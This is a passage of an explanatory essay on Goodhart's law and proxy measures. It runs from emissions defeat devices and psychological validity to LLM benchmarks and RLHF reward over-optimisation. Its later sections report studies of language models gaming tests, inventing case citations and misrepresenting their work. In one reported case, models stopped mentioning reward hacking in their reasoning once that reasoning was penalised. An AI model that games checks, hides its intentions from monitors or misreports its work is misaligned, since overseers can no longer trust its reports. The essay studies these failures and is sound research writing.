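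Thompson and colleagues also checked several innocent explanations for the gap. When they ran the portable equipment alongside the laboratory's instruments on Vehicle B, the nitrogen oxide readings agreed to within about 10%, a difference far too small to explain it. None of the cars showed a fault. The laboratory test includes a cold start, while the road tests started with warm engines, so emissions should have been lower on the road.

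The researchers still didn't know the cause. They suggested that Vehicle B's catalyst might be too small, or that the car might use too little of the fluid that helps clean its exhaust. They also warned against generalising from three cars. The explanation came on 3 September 2015, when, according to CAFEE, Volkswagen engineers admitted to California's regulator that they had used a "defeat device", software that recognised the laboratory test and reduced the emissions controls at other times.

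The laboratory had accurately measured what the cars emitted during the test. Those figures were a good guide to pollution on the road only as long as cars behaved the same way in both places, and Volkswagen's software made them behave differently. More precise laboratory instruments or repeated tests would not have revealed this. Regulators' and manufacturers' routine checks of cars already in use had not indicated a problem.

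The portable instruments revealed the gap because the software did not treat ordinary driving as a test. This resembles checking a mercury thermometer against a gas thermometer, except that a carmaker can adapt to a new check once it knows how the check works. Later in September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency told manufacturers that it might require extra tests for defeat devices. A regulator that wants less pollution on the road probably gains more from varied tests that carmakers can't predict than from removing the last few per cent of laboratory error.

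## Why social quantities are harder to target

Everyone agreed on what a gram of nitrogen oxides was, so a second set of instruments could settle how much the Volkswagens emitted. People who measure intelligence, education or welfare often disagree about what the quantity is, and they have no trusted instrument to check their measurements against. The people they measure may also change in response to being measured.

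### How psychologists check a test

Psychologists use the word "construct" for an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety. Researchers use a theory to infer it from things they can observe, such as answers on a test. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, asked how anyone could show that a test measures a construct when no existing measure is good enough to serve as the standard. They used the term "construct validity" for whether a test measures its construct.

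Cronbach and Meehl's method is to work out what a theory predicts and check whether the scores fit. In their example, scores on a test have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students mind failing more. Further studies find that the scores have a correlation of 0.45 with how tense the students seem to their friends and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but almost none with social class or career aims. This pattern fits the predictions of a theory of anxiety but not those of a theory of ambition.

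Cronbach and Meehl compare this process to the way thermometers replaced the sense of touch. Early intelligence tests gained acceptance because their scores agreed with teachers' judgements, but by 1955 psychologists trusted the tests more than the teachers. If a child scored 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, Cronbach and Meehl would have accepted the score and looked for something else that was holding the child back.

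Measurements of social quantities are much less precise than those in physics, where a laser rangefinder has an error of only a few millimetres. Suppose psychologists define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test has a correlation of 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16% (0.40 squared) of the reliable variation in its scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also has a correlation of 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, a tentative estimate is that at least 36% of the variation does reflect creativity. On these figures, the share that reflects creativity is between 36% and 84%. More studies would narrow that range.

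People also have to agree on the theory. Suppose one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open attacks on others, and another includes hostility that people suppress. Evidence that convinces the second psychologist that a test is valid may convince the first that it isn't. More data won't resolve the disagreement, because the two psychologists want to measure different things.

### What validity implies for a target

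Cronbach and Meehl describe using coaching to check whether a test measures how well pupils think. If coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their scores, the test is probably a good measure, but if it raises only the scores, the test is a poor one. A school that starts to pursue scores runs this check without meaning to, and a test that looked valid among uncoached pupils can then fail it.

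Messick (1994), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, criticised the traditional account of validity for ignoring the social consequences of using scores. On Messick's view, researchers have to justify what people do with a score as well as what they infer from it. The same test might be valid for finding pupils who need help but not for setting teachers' pay. Turning a measure into a target gives it a new use, and evidence that it was valid for the old use doesn't show that it is valid for the new one.

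In *The concept of validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden proposed a simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. By this standard, a school test remains valid after coaching as long as students' knowledge still affects their scores, but not if a teacher fills in every answer.

A measure can be valid in this sense and still be a bad target, because people may be able to change it without getting closer to the goal.

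Manheim cites the causal definition when warning against rewarding metrics that correlate with a goal but don't cause it. The warning is sensible, but it concerns causation in the opposite direction from the definition. Knowledge causes test scores rather than the other way around, yet rewarding scores can still work if studying is the easiest way to raise them.

### What a complete list would contain

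Whether anyone can list all the components of a construct depends on how the construct relates to its indicators, the things that researchers actually record. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden contrast two models:

- **Reflective:** the construct causes the indicators. Dominant people tend to agree with statements such as "I would make a good military leader", and researchers infer dominance from many such answers.
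- **Formative:** the indicators make up the construct. Researchers combine income, education and neighbourhood into socioeconomic status. A pay rise improves a person's status, and not the other way round.

These roughly match the earlier distinction between correlates and components. Reflective indicators are correlates, and formative indicators are components.

Adding reflective indicators averages out random error, as extra laser pulses do, but it doesn't make the specification complete. If everyone who wants a job exaggerates every answer by half a point, the average will be half a point too high, even with a thousand questions. An applicant could raise their score on every indicator without becoming any more dominant.

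A complete list does make sense for formative indicators. Franke, Preacher and Rigdon (2008), in *Proportional structural effects of formative indicators*, quote the rule that "omitting an indicator is omitting a part of the construct". Millimet and Paloyo (2026), in *On the (Mis)Use of Composite Indices*, add that omitting an indicator amounts to giving it zero weight. In their terms, a proxy that includes only some of the indicators is a formative index with some of its weights wrong.

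Researchers can treat the same construct as reflective or formative. Millimet and Paloyo mention a study that used a reflective model for people's ratings of their own health and a formative model for objective health measures. Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, consider the two-way division too simple, partly because some variables influence a construct without being indicators of it. Good teaching, for example, increases knowledge but isn't part of it.

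The right weights also depend on what the index is for. Franke and colleagues use the example of beer, wine and spirits. Researchers can combine the three into a measure of alcohol consumption to explain drunkenness, or into a measure of liquid or calorie intake to explain why people feel full. A pint of beer at 4% contains about 2.3 times as much alcohol as a 25-millilitre measure of spirits at 40%, but about 23 times as much liquid, so no single set of weights suits both purposes.

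Franke and colleagues found the same problem in data on 331 films. They combined the drawing power of the stars, the director and the producer into an index of how attractive a film's personnel were. All three mattered for box-office income, with the director counting most. For the number of screens showing the film, the stars counted most and the producer had no clear effect. For reviews, only the director clearly mattered. The makeup of "attractive personnel" therefore depended on the outcome being predicted, so a studio could not have written one fixed definition of it into a target.

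Millimet and Paloyo report similar instability in economics and politics. When they studied local health and the change in the Republican vote between 2020 and 2024, among other cases, their conclusions often depended on how they built the index, whereas converting a physical measurement from metres to feet doesn't reverse a result.

### When measuring disturbs the object

Constructs are hard to define, but that alone doesn't explain why they get harder to measure once someone sets a target. In *An analysis of Goodhart's law toward a shared conceptual framework of measurement*, Mari and Ruffini (2018) look for the additional condition needed to explain this. Like Davies, they use the thermostat as a counterexample to the popular version of the law.

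They found a physical precedent in the loading effect in electrical engineering. Suppose two 10,000-ohm resistors are connected in series to a 10-volt supply, with 5 volts across each. Connecting a voltmeter across one of them changes the circuit, because the meter lets some current through. If the meter's resistance is also 10,000 ohms, the voltage across that resistor drops to 3.33 volts. If the meter's resistance is 10 million ohms, the voltage drops by only 0.0025 volts. At the other extreme, a radio telescope has no effect on the star it observes.

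Mari and Ruffini argue that people can show a generalised loading effect, better known as the Hawthorne effect, in which they behave differently because they know that someone is observing them. They give three conditions for it:

- The object of the measurement knows about the measurement.
- It can change its state as a result.
- It has an interest in doing so.

Under their revised law, a quantity that becomes a target is no longer a good one to measure if this effect is present. Unlike a room, which meets none of the three conditions, an employee facing a performance review usually meets them all.

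The disturbance is also easier to correct for in the physical case than in the social one. An engineer who knows the resistances can calculate from the 3.33-volt reading that the undisturbed voltage was 5 volts. Hennessy and Goodhart's correction for exaggeration works in much the same way, but Mari and Ruffini point out that employees' responses depend on so many personal factors that nobody can predict them well.

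The three conditions don't quite separate social measurement from physical measurement, because physical measurements become vulnerable in the same way whenever someone with a stake in the result controls the object. A car has no knowledge of a laboratory test or interest in its result, but Volkswagen's engineers had both. The revised law also leaves out failures that don't involve anyone reacting to the measure, such as when luck raises a winning applicant's mark.

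The disturbance that measurement causes is sometimes welcome. Mari and Ruffini end with the idea that measurement can be a tool for changing the thing being measured. English ambulance services, for example, probably became faster because the government measured and published their response times.

### Law schools and their rankings

Institutions can change much more thoroughly than an employee who works harder during a review. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied how American law schools responded to the U.S. News & World Report rankings. According to ABA Journal's *Law Deans Hate Rankings, but Help Perpetuate Them, Article Says*, they interviewed 137 administrators and faculty members as part of their research. They found that most schools had strategies for manipulating their rank, that many spent heavily on improving it, and that the rankings affected even trivial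 decisions.

Many schools broke their rank down into the parts of the ranking formula, decided which parts they could most easily change, and set targets for the test scores and grades of the students they admitted. The students and their scores were real, so this was not falsification. But a school that admits people to reach a target average will turn away some applicants it would otherwise have wanted.

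A single scale also changes how people see the differences between schools. Suppose one school trains lawyers for small towns in its region and another prepares graduates for large firms. If a ranking puts the first at number 90 and the second at number 30, people may see them as worse and better schools rather than two kinds of school, and the first has a reason to become more like the second. Sociologists use the term "commensuration" for converting different qualities into amounts of one quantity.

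A ranking can also become accurate because people act on it. Data on law schools from 1996 to 2003 indicate that a school's rank affected applicants' decisions and the school's own admissions. Suppose two schools are equally good and one ranks higher by luck. More of the strongest applicants then choose that school, so it has better students and deserves its higher place in the next ranking. The initial error has created a real difference between the schools. This makes the measure more accurate, whereas the usual complaint about targets is that they make a measure less informative.

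The interviews can't show how the schools would have developed without a ranking, and deans who dislike the ranking have a reason to blame it for unpopular choices. The admissions data are better evidence that the ranking itself had an effect, because they record what applicants and schools did.

### Managers who mistake the measure for the goal

A dean who chases a rank may know that it isn't the same as a good legal education, but other people lose sight of the difference. Accounting researchers call this surrogation. For example, a manager whose job is to satisfy customers starts to think of the customer survey score as customer satisfaction.

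Outsiders cannot easily distinguish surrogation from ordinary self-interest. The American bank Wells Fargo wanted long-term relationships with its customers and tracked how many of its products each customer had. Employees then opened accounts that customers had not asked for. Managers may have come to believe that more accounts meant better relationships, but pay and pressure from above could explain the scandal just as well.

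Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler, whose work Manheim cites, tried to separate the two explanations experimentally. They found that people in the role of managers tended to treat a measure of a strategy as if it were the strategy, even when maximising the measure worked against the strategy. Paying them according to the measure strengthened this tendency. It persisted after the payments stopped, and also when favouring the measure cost participants money, so wanting money doesn't fully explain it. Pay strengthened the tendency less when it was based on several measures of the strategy instead of one.

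In later experiments, managers who had helped choose the strategy were less prone to surrogation, the mistake of treating a measure as the goal it stands for. Taking part in the discussion without choosing did not seem to have the same effect. Another group of researchers found that showing managers a measure could produce surrogation even when their pay did not depend on it.

Surrogation makes people less likely to notice damage they don't measure, which weakens the safeguard AnthonyMouse saw in letting them set their own targets. A manager who has come to see the survey score as satisfaction itself has no reason to look for dissatisfied customers while the score is high.

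### When people adopt the metric as their own value

A manager who has confused the score with the goal still wants satisfied customers, so someone can point out the mistake. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a deeper change called value capture, in which simplified metrics replace people's own complex values. Neth agrees with Nguyen that something goes wrong but finds it unclear exactly what, because proxies also help people make decisions when their true values are too complicated to measure.

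In Neth's example, a university department counts publications, and its members respond by flooding journals with variations of the same paper. As long as they still want to do significant and original work, they can see that they are doing less of it. But suppose that after some years they just want to publish as many papers as possible. The proxy then matches the goal exactly, because the goal has become the proxy. By the members' current standards, the specification is perfect and the department is thriving, even though they have lost most of what they wanted when they started counting.

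The idea of a complete specification depends on the goal staying the same while people write it down and pursue it. If pursuing a measure changes what people want, a specification that was complete at the start can become incomplete. An incomplete one can also come to seem complete, only because people have stopped caring about what it left out. A metric that satisfies everyone affected may therefore have been a bad choice originally.

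But some changes of this kind are improvements. Someone who counts steps to lose weight may come to love walking. A surgeon who has to report infections may start to care about precautions that once seemed trivial. Holding people to the values they had when they chose a metric would rule out these changes too.

People's original goals may also have been confused. Manheim points out that schools are supposed to prepare pupils for work, make them curious, turn them into informed citizens and help them lead satisfying lives, and that these aims often conflict. Committee members may want incompatible things without knowing it. Arguing about what to measure can force them to work out what they want, and a clear compromise may be better than the confused goals it replaces.

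It is hard to tell improvement from capture, because people whose values have changed will judge the change by their new values. A rough test is whether they would continue the activity without the metric. Someone who has come to love walking would still walk if their step counter broke, while someone who wanted only a higher count would probably stop.

### What a benchmark score measures

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, measure progress with benchmarks, which are sets of scored questions or tasks. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, notes that researchers mostly report benchmark scores as if they were capabilities. For example, if a model does well on a set of mathematics problems, they conclude that it can reason mathematically. Users care about that wider ability because they want the model to do their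 taxes or teach their children.

Mathematical reasoning is a construct, so a benchmark needs the same kind of evidence as a psychological test. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how much of this evidence benchmark designers provide. They searched the proceedings of six leading conferences for papers that introduced a language-model benchmark, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 papers that qualified. Their main findings were:

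- **Definitions:** 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but almost half of these definitions were of contested concepts, such as harmlessness.
- **Components:** 61% treated the ability as a combination of several others.
- **Sampling:** 12% took their questions entirely from datasets that were easy to obtain, and another 27% did so in part. Only 17% used any random sampling.
- **Realism:** fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
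- **Statistics:** 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.
- **Validity:** 53% offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure.

Reusing existing questions in a benchmark can misrepresent an ability in ways that are easy to overlook. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that pupils take without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark that reuses the questions doesn't test how a model copes with awkward numbers.

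These percentages are approximate, because two people who independently reviewed the same 46 papers agreed only moderately. The review also covers only papers up to 2024 and omits benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, so it may not describe the tests developers rely on most today. It does show that poor definitions and sampling were common even in peer-reviewed work.

Combining many benchmarks should help, since their separate flaws partly cancel out. Psychologists do this with factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden abilities that would explain the correlations between many scores. When Kearns applied it to language models, the dominant "ability" appeared to be mostly a stand-in for model size, which developers already knew. Larger models do better on nearly everything.

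Kearns then built a model in which size affects capabilities, and capabilities affect scores, with some measurement error. Its estimates predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an earlier method that ignored measurement error. But a good statistical fit does not prove that the capabilities exist. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden cite a demonstration in which a researcher treated people's coin tosses as answers to test questions, and the data fitted a standard model of ability perfectly.

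### Replacing fixed tests

Even a well-designed benchmark can deteriorate with use, because models learn from vast amounts of text that may include its questions and answers. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a popular set of primary-school mathematics problems, generally valid for its narrow purpose. But models did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because they had seen some of the originals in training.

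Keeping the questions out of the training data does not fully solve this. Developers try many techniques and keep those that raise scores on popular benchmarks, so over time they select methods that suit those tests. This can happen even if everyone acts in good faith and the model neither knows about the test nor has any interest in the result, so Mari and Ruffini's conditions don't cover it.

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) describes a tighter loop, in which benchmarks feed directly into the reward a model is trained to maximise and the model adapts while evaluators are still testing it. Benchmarks can affect the reward in this way when developers train on similar tasks. The claim that models adapt during testing is overstated as a general description, because running a test does not by itself change a model's parameters. Someone has to train the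 model further or choose between versions of it. The essay recommends relying less on measurement to oversee AI and more on continuing learning and inquiry.

Bean and colleagues recommend less drastic changes, such as keeping some questions secret and checking whether models have already seen the rest. They also mention dynamic benchmarks, which change over time, and programs that generate new problems. If a program changes the names and numbers in a word problem every time, a model can't rely on a memorised answer.

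New questions don't fix a bad definition, though. If the program produces only one type of word problem, developers can train a model to solve that type without improving its reasoning elsewhere. Investigators who are free to change the test can check for this, but the more they change it, the harder it becomes to compare this year's models with last year's.

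## What happens when AI systems are trained on proxies

Developers optimize a score much more strongly when they use it as the reward in training than when they only use it to compare finished models on a benchmark, because each round of training changes the model in whatever way raises the score.

### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read pairs of answers from a language model and choose the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices. It gives each answer a number, and if answer A's number is D higher than answer B's, the predicted chance that people prefer A is

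1/(1 + exp(−D))

An answer that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a 2-point lead raises the chance to 88%. The developers then train the language model to write answers with high scores. To save money, they can have another AI model compare the answers, but the reward then has the same blind spots as that model. For mathematics and programming, they can often use an automatic check that compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the program on a set of tests.

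An automatic check is still a proxy, even though it doesn't have to predict what people like. As *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out, a check of the final answer gives the same reward to sound reasoning and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. A student who wants to learn the method needs sound reasoning, so for that student the check omits part of the goal.

### A true score that rises and then falls

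Checking whether training on a reward model keeps improving answers requires a separate measure of their quality. Asking people often enough is expensive, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a large reward model, which they called the gold model. It had 6 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

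They optimised separately with best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, and reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself. With each method, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls this pattern over-optimisation.

Two simple formulas fitted the gold scores:

- **Best-of-n:** d(α − βd)
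- **Reinforcement learning:** d(α − β ln d)

Here d measures how far optimisation has moved the answers from the model's original ones. It is the square root of a standard statistical measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation pulls it down.

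With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n formula gives these results:

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 5.00 | 0 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first hundred answers. The score peaks at about 1,400, and only an extremely large number of answers would cancel the whole gain.

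Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000. It predicted the new scores well, which is evidence that it holds beyond the data used to choose it. But the formula implies that the gold score eventually falls without limit, and no experiment over a finite range can establish that.

### Why the gold score fell

Independent, normally distributed noise would have slowed the rise in the gold score but not reversed it. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to the extremal mechanism. As optimisation continues, the answers become less like those the proxy was trained on, so its scores become less reliable. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

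The proxy failed because it scored text inaccurately in cases unlike its training data. A longer list of components would not have fixed this, because the proxy already received the same text as the gold model. Larger proxies and more training comparisons improved accuracy, so the gold score reached a higher peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance.

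Collecting new comparisons during training should also help. Suppose developers divide the distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the stage distances sum to d, the formula for reinforcement learning gives a final score higher by βd ln k. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it, and they expect it to fail when the stages become very short.

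When Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. This was unexpected, since a larger model might exploit a proxy sooner. Two sizes are weak evidence about much larger models, and the researchers warned that their formulas might break down once models could deliberately manipulate the reward.

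The experiment also doesn't test whether the gold model was right. It treats the gold score as the goal, so it leaves out every difference between the judges' choices and what people really want. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier case in which people trained a robotic hand by judging its behaviour, and it learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball.

A public example of this other gap came in 2025, when OpenAI found that an update had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to the lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, expert testers had said that the model "felt off", but none of the tests used to decide on its release measured sycophancy. A fuller list of components to evaluate would have helped.

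A proxy that differs from the goal only in scale never breaks, however hard it is optimised, and many proxies with larger differences also keep helping. The same lecture's claim that optimising a proxy hard enough always breaks it is therefore too strong.

### How often the true reward drops

Karwowski and colleagues measured how often the rise and fall occurs in decision problems small enough for a computer to solve almost exactly. In some, an agent moves around a grid and earns or loses reward on each square. In others, it tries to avoid falling off a cliff, chooses branches of a tree, or moves between states with random probabilities.

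For each problem, they drew two reward functions at random and set a random share of the values to zero. One function served as the true reward, R₀. They mixed it with the other, R₁, to make ten proxies at different distances from the truth:

proxy = (1 − t)R₀ + tR₁

They then increased the optimisation pressure in steps, taking behaviour from nearly random to nearly optimal for the proxy, and recorded the true reward at each step.

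In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward ended below a level it had reached under weaker optimisation pressure. In the other 80.7%, the strongest pressure produced a true reward at least as high as any weaker pressure did. The proxies in these cases were still imperfect, and optimising them could produce worse behaviour than optimising the true reward.

The 19.3% result shows that the pattern doesn't require noise, deception or a complicated model. The proxy included the true reward except where t = 1, so the failures came mostly from wrong trade-offs. The figure doesn't estimate how often real training goes wrong, because designers don't draw rewards at random and it counts even tiny drops.

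### Why the path turns

Karwowski and colleagues explain the drop with geometry. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies form a shape with flat sides, and each reward function points in a direction through it. Optimisation first moves in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the goal's, performance on the goal improves too. When the path reaches a side of the shape, it has to turn and follow that side, which may make performance on the goal worse.

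The earlier budget example, with the goal 2a + b, the proxy a + 2b and a limit of 5 on a + b, works in the same way. The two directions are only 37 degrees apart. Starting with one unit of each component, the path that raises the proxy fastest passes through these points:

| Stage | a | b | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| The budget runs out | 2 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| End | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

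Both components grow until the budget runs out. After that, the optimiser can raise the proxy only by reducing a to increase b, which lowers the goal. With the proxy 1.1a + b, it instead reduces b to increase a once the budget runs out, and the goal keeps rising until it reaches 10.

Real decision problems have many more sides, so the path turns many times. Each turn takes the path further from the proxy's original direction, which makes a drop more likely late in training. A proxy closer to the goal is less likely to cause a drop. In the budget example, a designer could prevent the drop by correcting the trade-offs.

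### A legal model that stopped answering

In the experiments so far, the true score usually rose at first. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, describe a case where it didn't. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward was based on counts of citations, legal jargon and words, put on a common scale and weighted 1, 0.7 and 0.3. It ignored whether the answer was correct. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely.

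Over the course of training, the proxy rose from −0.5 to 1.7. The true reward, which was 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, stayed near zero. Sahoo and Shenk also tested the model on 320 new questions before and after training:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Gave an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
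| Correct when it gave one | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Jargon terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |

The model had mostly stopped giving answers. Its instructions were to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", but responses were limited to 256 tokens (words or parts of words). The reward kept increasing with length up to about 308 words, more than the limit allowed. By the end of training, responses reached the limit, which probably cut off the final line.

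This closely matches Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of omitted components. Space is limited and only words are rewarded, so optimisation fills the space with words and leaves less room for answers. The evidence doesn't establish that the trained model learned to avoid committing itself, because a longer limit might have let it finish. It also doesn't show that the model became better at law when it did answer, because the 65.7% is based on only about 35 answers and the same figure fell on a smaller set of questions.

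The average true reward fell from 0.10 to about 0.03, which understates the damage. Before training, the model was right on 50% of the questions and wrong on 40%. Afterwards, it was right on 7.2% and wrong on about 3.7%. The true reward penalizes a wrong answer as much as it rewards a right one, so the drop in wrong answers offset most of the drop in right ones. Little was lost by that standard, but the model became almost useless to anyone who needs an answer. The researchers' measure of the goal therefore contained its own trade-off between giving right answers and avoiding wrong ones.

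Checking the correlation between proxy and goal before training would have given some warning. Responses that looked more lawyerly, which mostly meant longer ones, were already slightly less likely to be correct. When the correlation starts near or below zero, there is little reason to expect training on the proxy to advance the goal, even at first. Accuracy on the smaller set of questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of the 476 training steps.

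### What a fuller legal reward would change

Sahoo and Shenk recommend adding correctness to the reward. They calculate that a bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1 on the old proxy, while the trained model's long responses average about 1.0. The weight on correctness must therefore exceed about 2 for a short correct answer to outscore a long response that gives no answer.

A much smaller weight on the missing component would probably be enough to bring back the answer line. Each extra word reportedly adds about 0.0045 points, so making room for a two-word answer lowers the score by less than 0.01. The model could then answer and still fill the rest of the space with jargon. Adding the missing component would prevent the collapse, but preventing the padding too requires roughly the right weight.

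Correctness is also easy to add here only because every question has a known answer. For open-ended legal advice, someone would have to judge the response, and that judgement would be another proxy.

The citations also needed a better measurement. Sahoo and Shenk extracted 12 case names from the trained model's responses to the smaller set of questions. All 12 passed an automatic test of whether they looked like case names, but the test didn't check whether the cases existed. One possibly memorised name, *Boxx v. Long*, appeared five times. The researchers suggest rewarding only citations found in a legal database. This would remove the reward for invented cases, though a model could still cite real cases irrelevant to the question.

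The study's warning score, designed to detect responses that looked lawyerly without being correct, also failed because it depended almost entirely on length. Training pushed the score close to its maximum for nearly every response, so it could no longer distinguish good responses from bad ones. Measurements that share a flaw with the reward can't independently check the reward, just as comparing two mercury thermometers can't show whether mercury expands evenly. The study used one model and one training run, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems.

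### Penalising what a model writes about cheating

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model plans to cheat on a test, the plan often appears in that reasoning, where developers can catch it. Developers may be tempted to also penalise such reasoning during training.

In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025), researchers used one language model to check another's chain of thought (CoT), its written reasoning, for signs of cheating. When they included this monitor in the reward and optimised only lightly, the resulting agents were both more capable and better aligned.

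Google reported a less favourable case in October 2026. According to Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally been applied to a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's safety report. The training run was small and not part of any production model. Over the course of the run:

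- Features of solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common.
- Words about hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning.
- The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Openly discussed hacks may have fallen by much less than 61%. Suppose the number of hacks grew in line with the 26%, from 100 to 126. The number mentioned openly would have fallen from about 89 to 80, and the number not mentioned would have risen from about 11 to 46. In that case, a developer who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even though hacking had increased.

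This is a causal failure, in which training acts directly on the measure. Mentions of hacking are an effect of hacking, so a model can remove them and still hack. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, these mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise in hacking, since training on an imperfect reward could have increased hacking anyway.

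When a model's reasoning doesn't mention an intention to deceive, the model isn't always concealing one. *why do models task game*, a study mainly of DeepSeek v4 Pro, found that models often misrepresent their work without any sign of a plan to deceive. Typically, the model just writes in its reasoning that it will now summarise what it has done. A monitor that looks for stated intentions would miss these cases even if nobody had ever penalised the reasoning.

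Adding terms to a reward therefore does not always make the specification more complete. The penalty added a term to Google's reward, but that term only correlated with honest work and was not part of it. A reliable check on the solutions themselves would have been closer to the goal. If that check were incomplete, the hacking could shift to whatever it missed, but the reasoning would still be available as evidence.

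### Gaming the tests

Programming tests give models a particularly direct way to raise their scores without achieving the goal. A model that can't write a working program may still pass by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected results. To measure how often models cheat in ways like this, evaluators can set tasks that have no honest solution, so any pass must involve cheating.

Anthropic included such tasks in its 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of these results, compares that model with an earlier one, Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the share of attempts in which each model hacked, with and without an instruction not to.

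| Task | Model | No instruction | Told not to hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible programming problems | Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Impossible programming problems | Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible tasks on a computer screen | Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Impossible tasks on a computer screen | Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The instruction not to hack makes the specification fuller by adding, in plain words, something the tests leave out. It cut the newer model's hacking by about half on the programming problems and by more than two-thirds on the screen tasks. The older model hacked more often on the screen tasks when told not to, though that increase may be chance. Still, a specification in words works only as well as the model follows it, and training on tests that reward hacks can make the model less likely to follow it.

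These rates don't describe ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested a wider range of tasks across eight settings, five of which did not involve programming. In most settings, every model sometimes took unintended actions that earned a high score. Grok 4 did so most often and Claude models least. Using reinforcement learning to train models to reason raised the rate substantially, and a larger reasoning budget during that training raised it slightly.

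This finding fits Gao and colleagues' warning that more capable models might manipulate their rewards. But it doesn't mean the training made the models worse overall. If a model solves 30 more tasks legitimately and cheats on five more, the training has increased both its usefulness and its hacking. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm the added cheating does and whether anyone notices it.

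It is also unclear which part of training is responsible for hacking. The study of DeepSeek v4 Pro found that models that cheat more on long tasks also tend to invent plausible answers to impossible questions more often, such as how to use a software tool that doesn't exist. This might reflect a general tendency to bluff, or just that some developers put less effort into preventing both. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much each training pressure makes a trait more common. If developers could do this for hacking, they would know whether to fix a particular test or change the training more broadly.

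Cheating rates may already be falling. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a December report that found the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. How reassuring such a result is depends on how the evaluators detect cheating. A drop on impossible tasks is fairly strong evidence, because a model can pass those only by cheating, so evaluators don't have to rely on what it writes. A drop in how often models mention cheating would be much weaker evidence, since mentions fell during Google's training run while signs of hacking increased.

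## Ways of using an imperfect proxy

Developers and institutions often know that a proxy is flawed but have nothing better to use. They can limit the damage by optimising it less, revising it as they go, combining it with other proxies or keeping parts of it secret. Each remedy relies on an assumption about the proxy's errors.

### Stopping early

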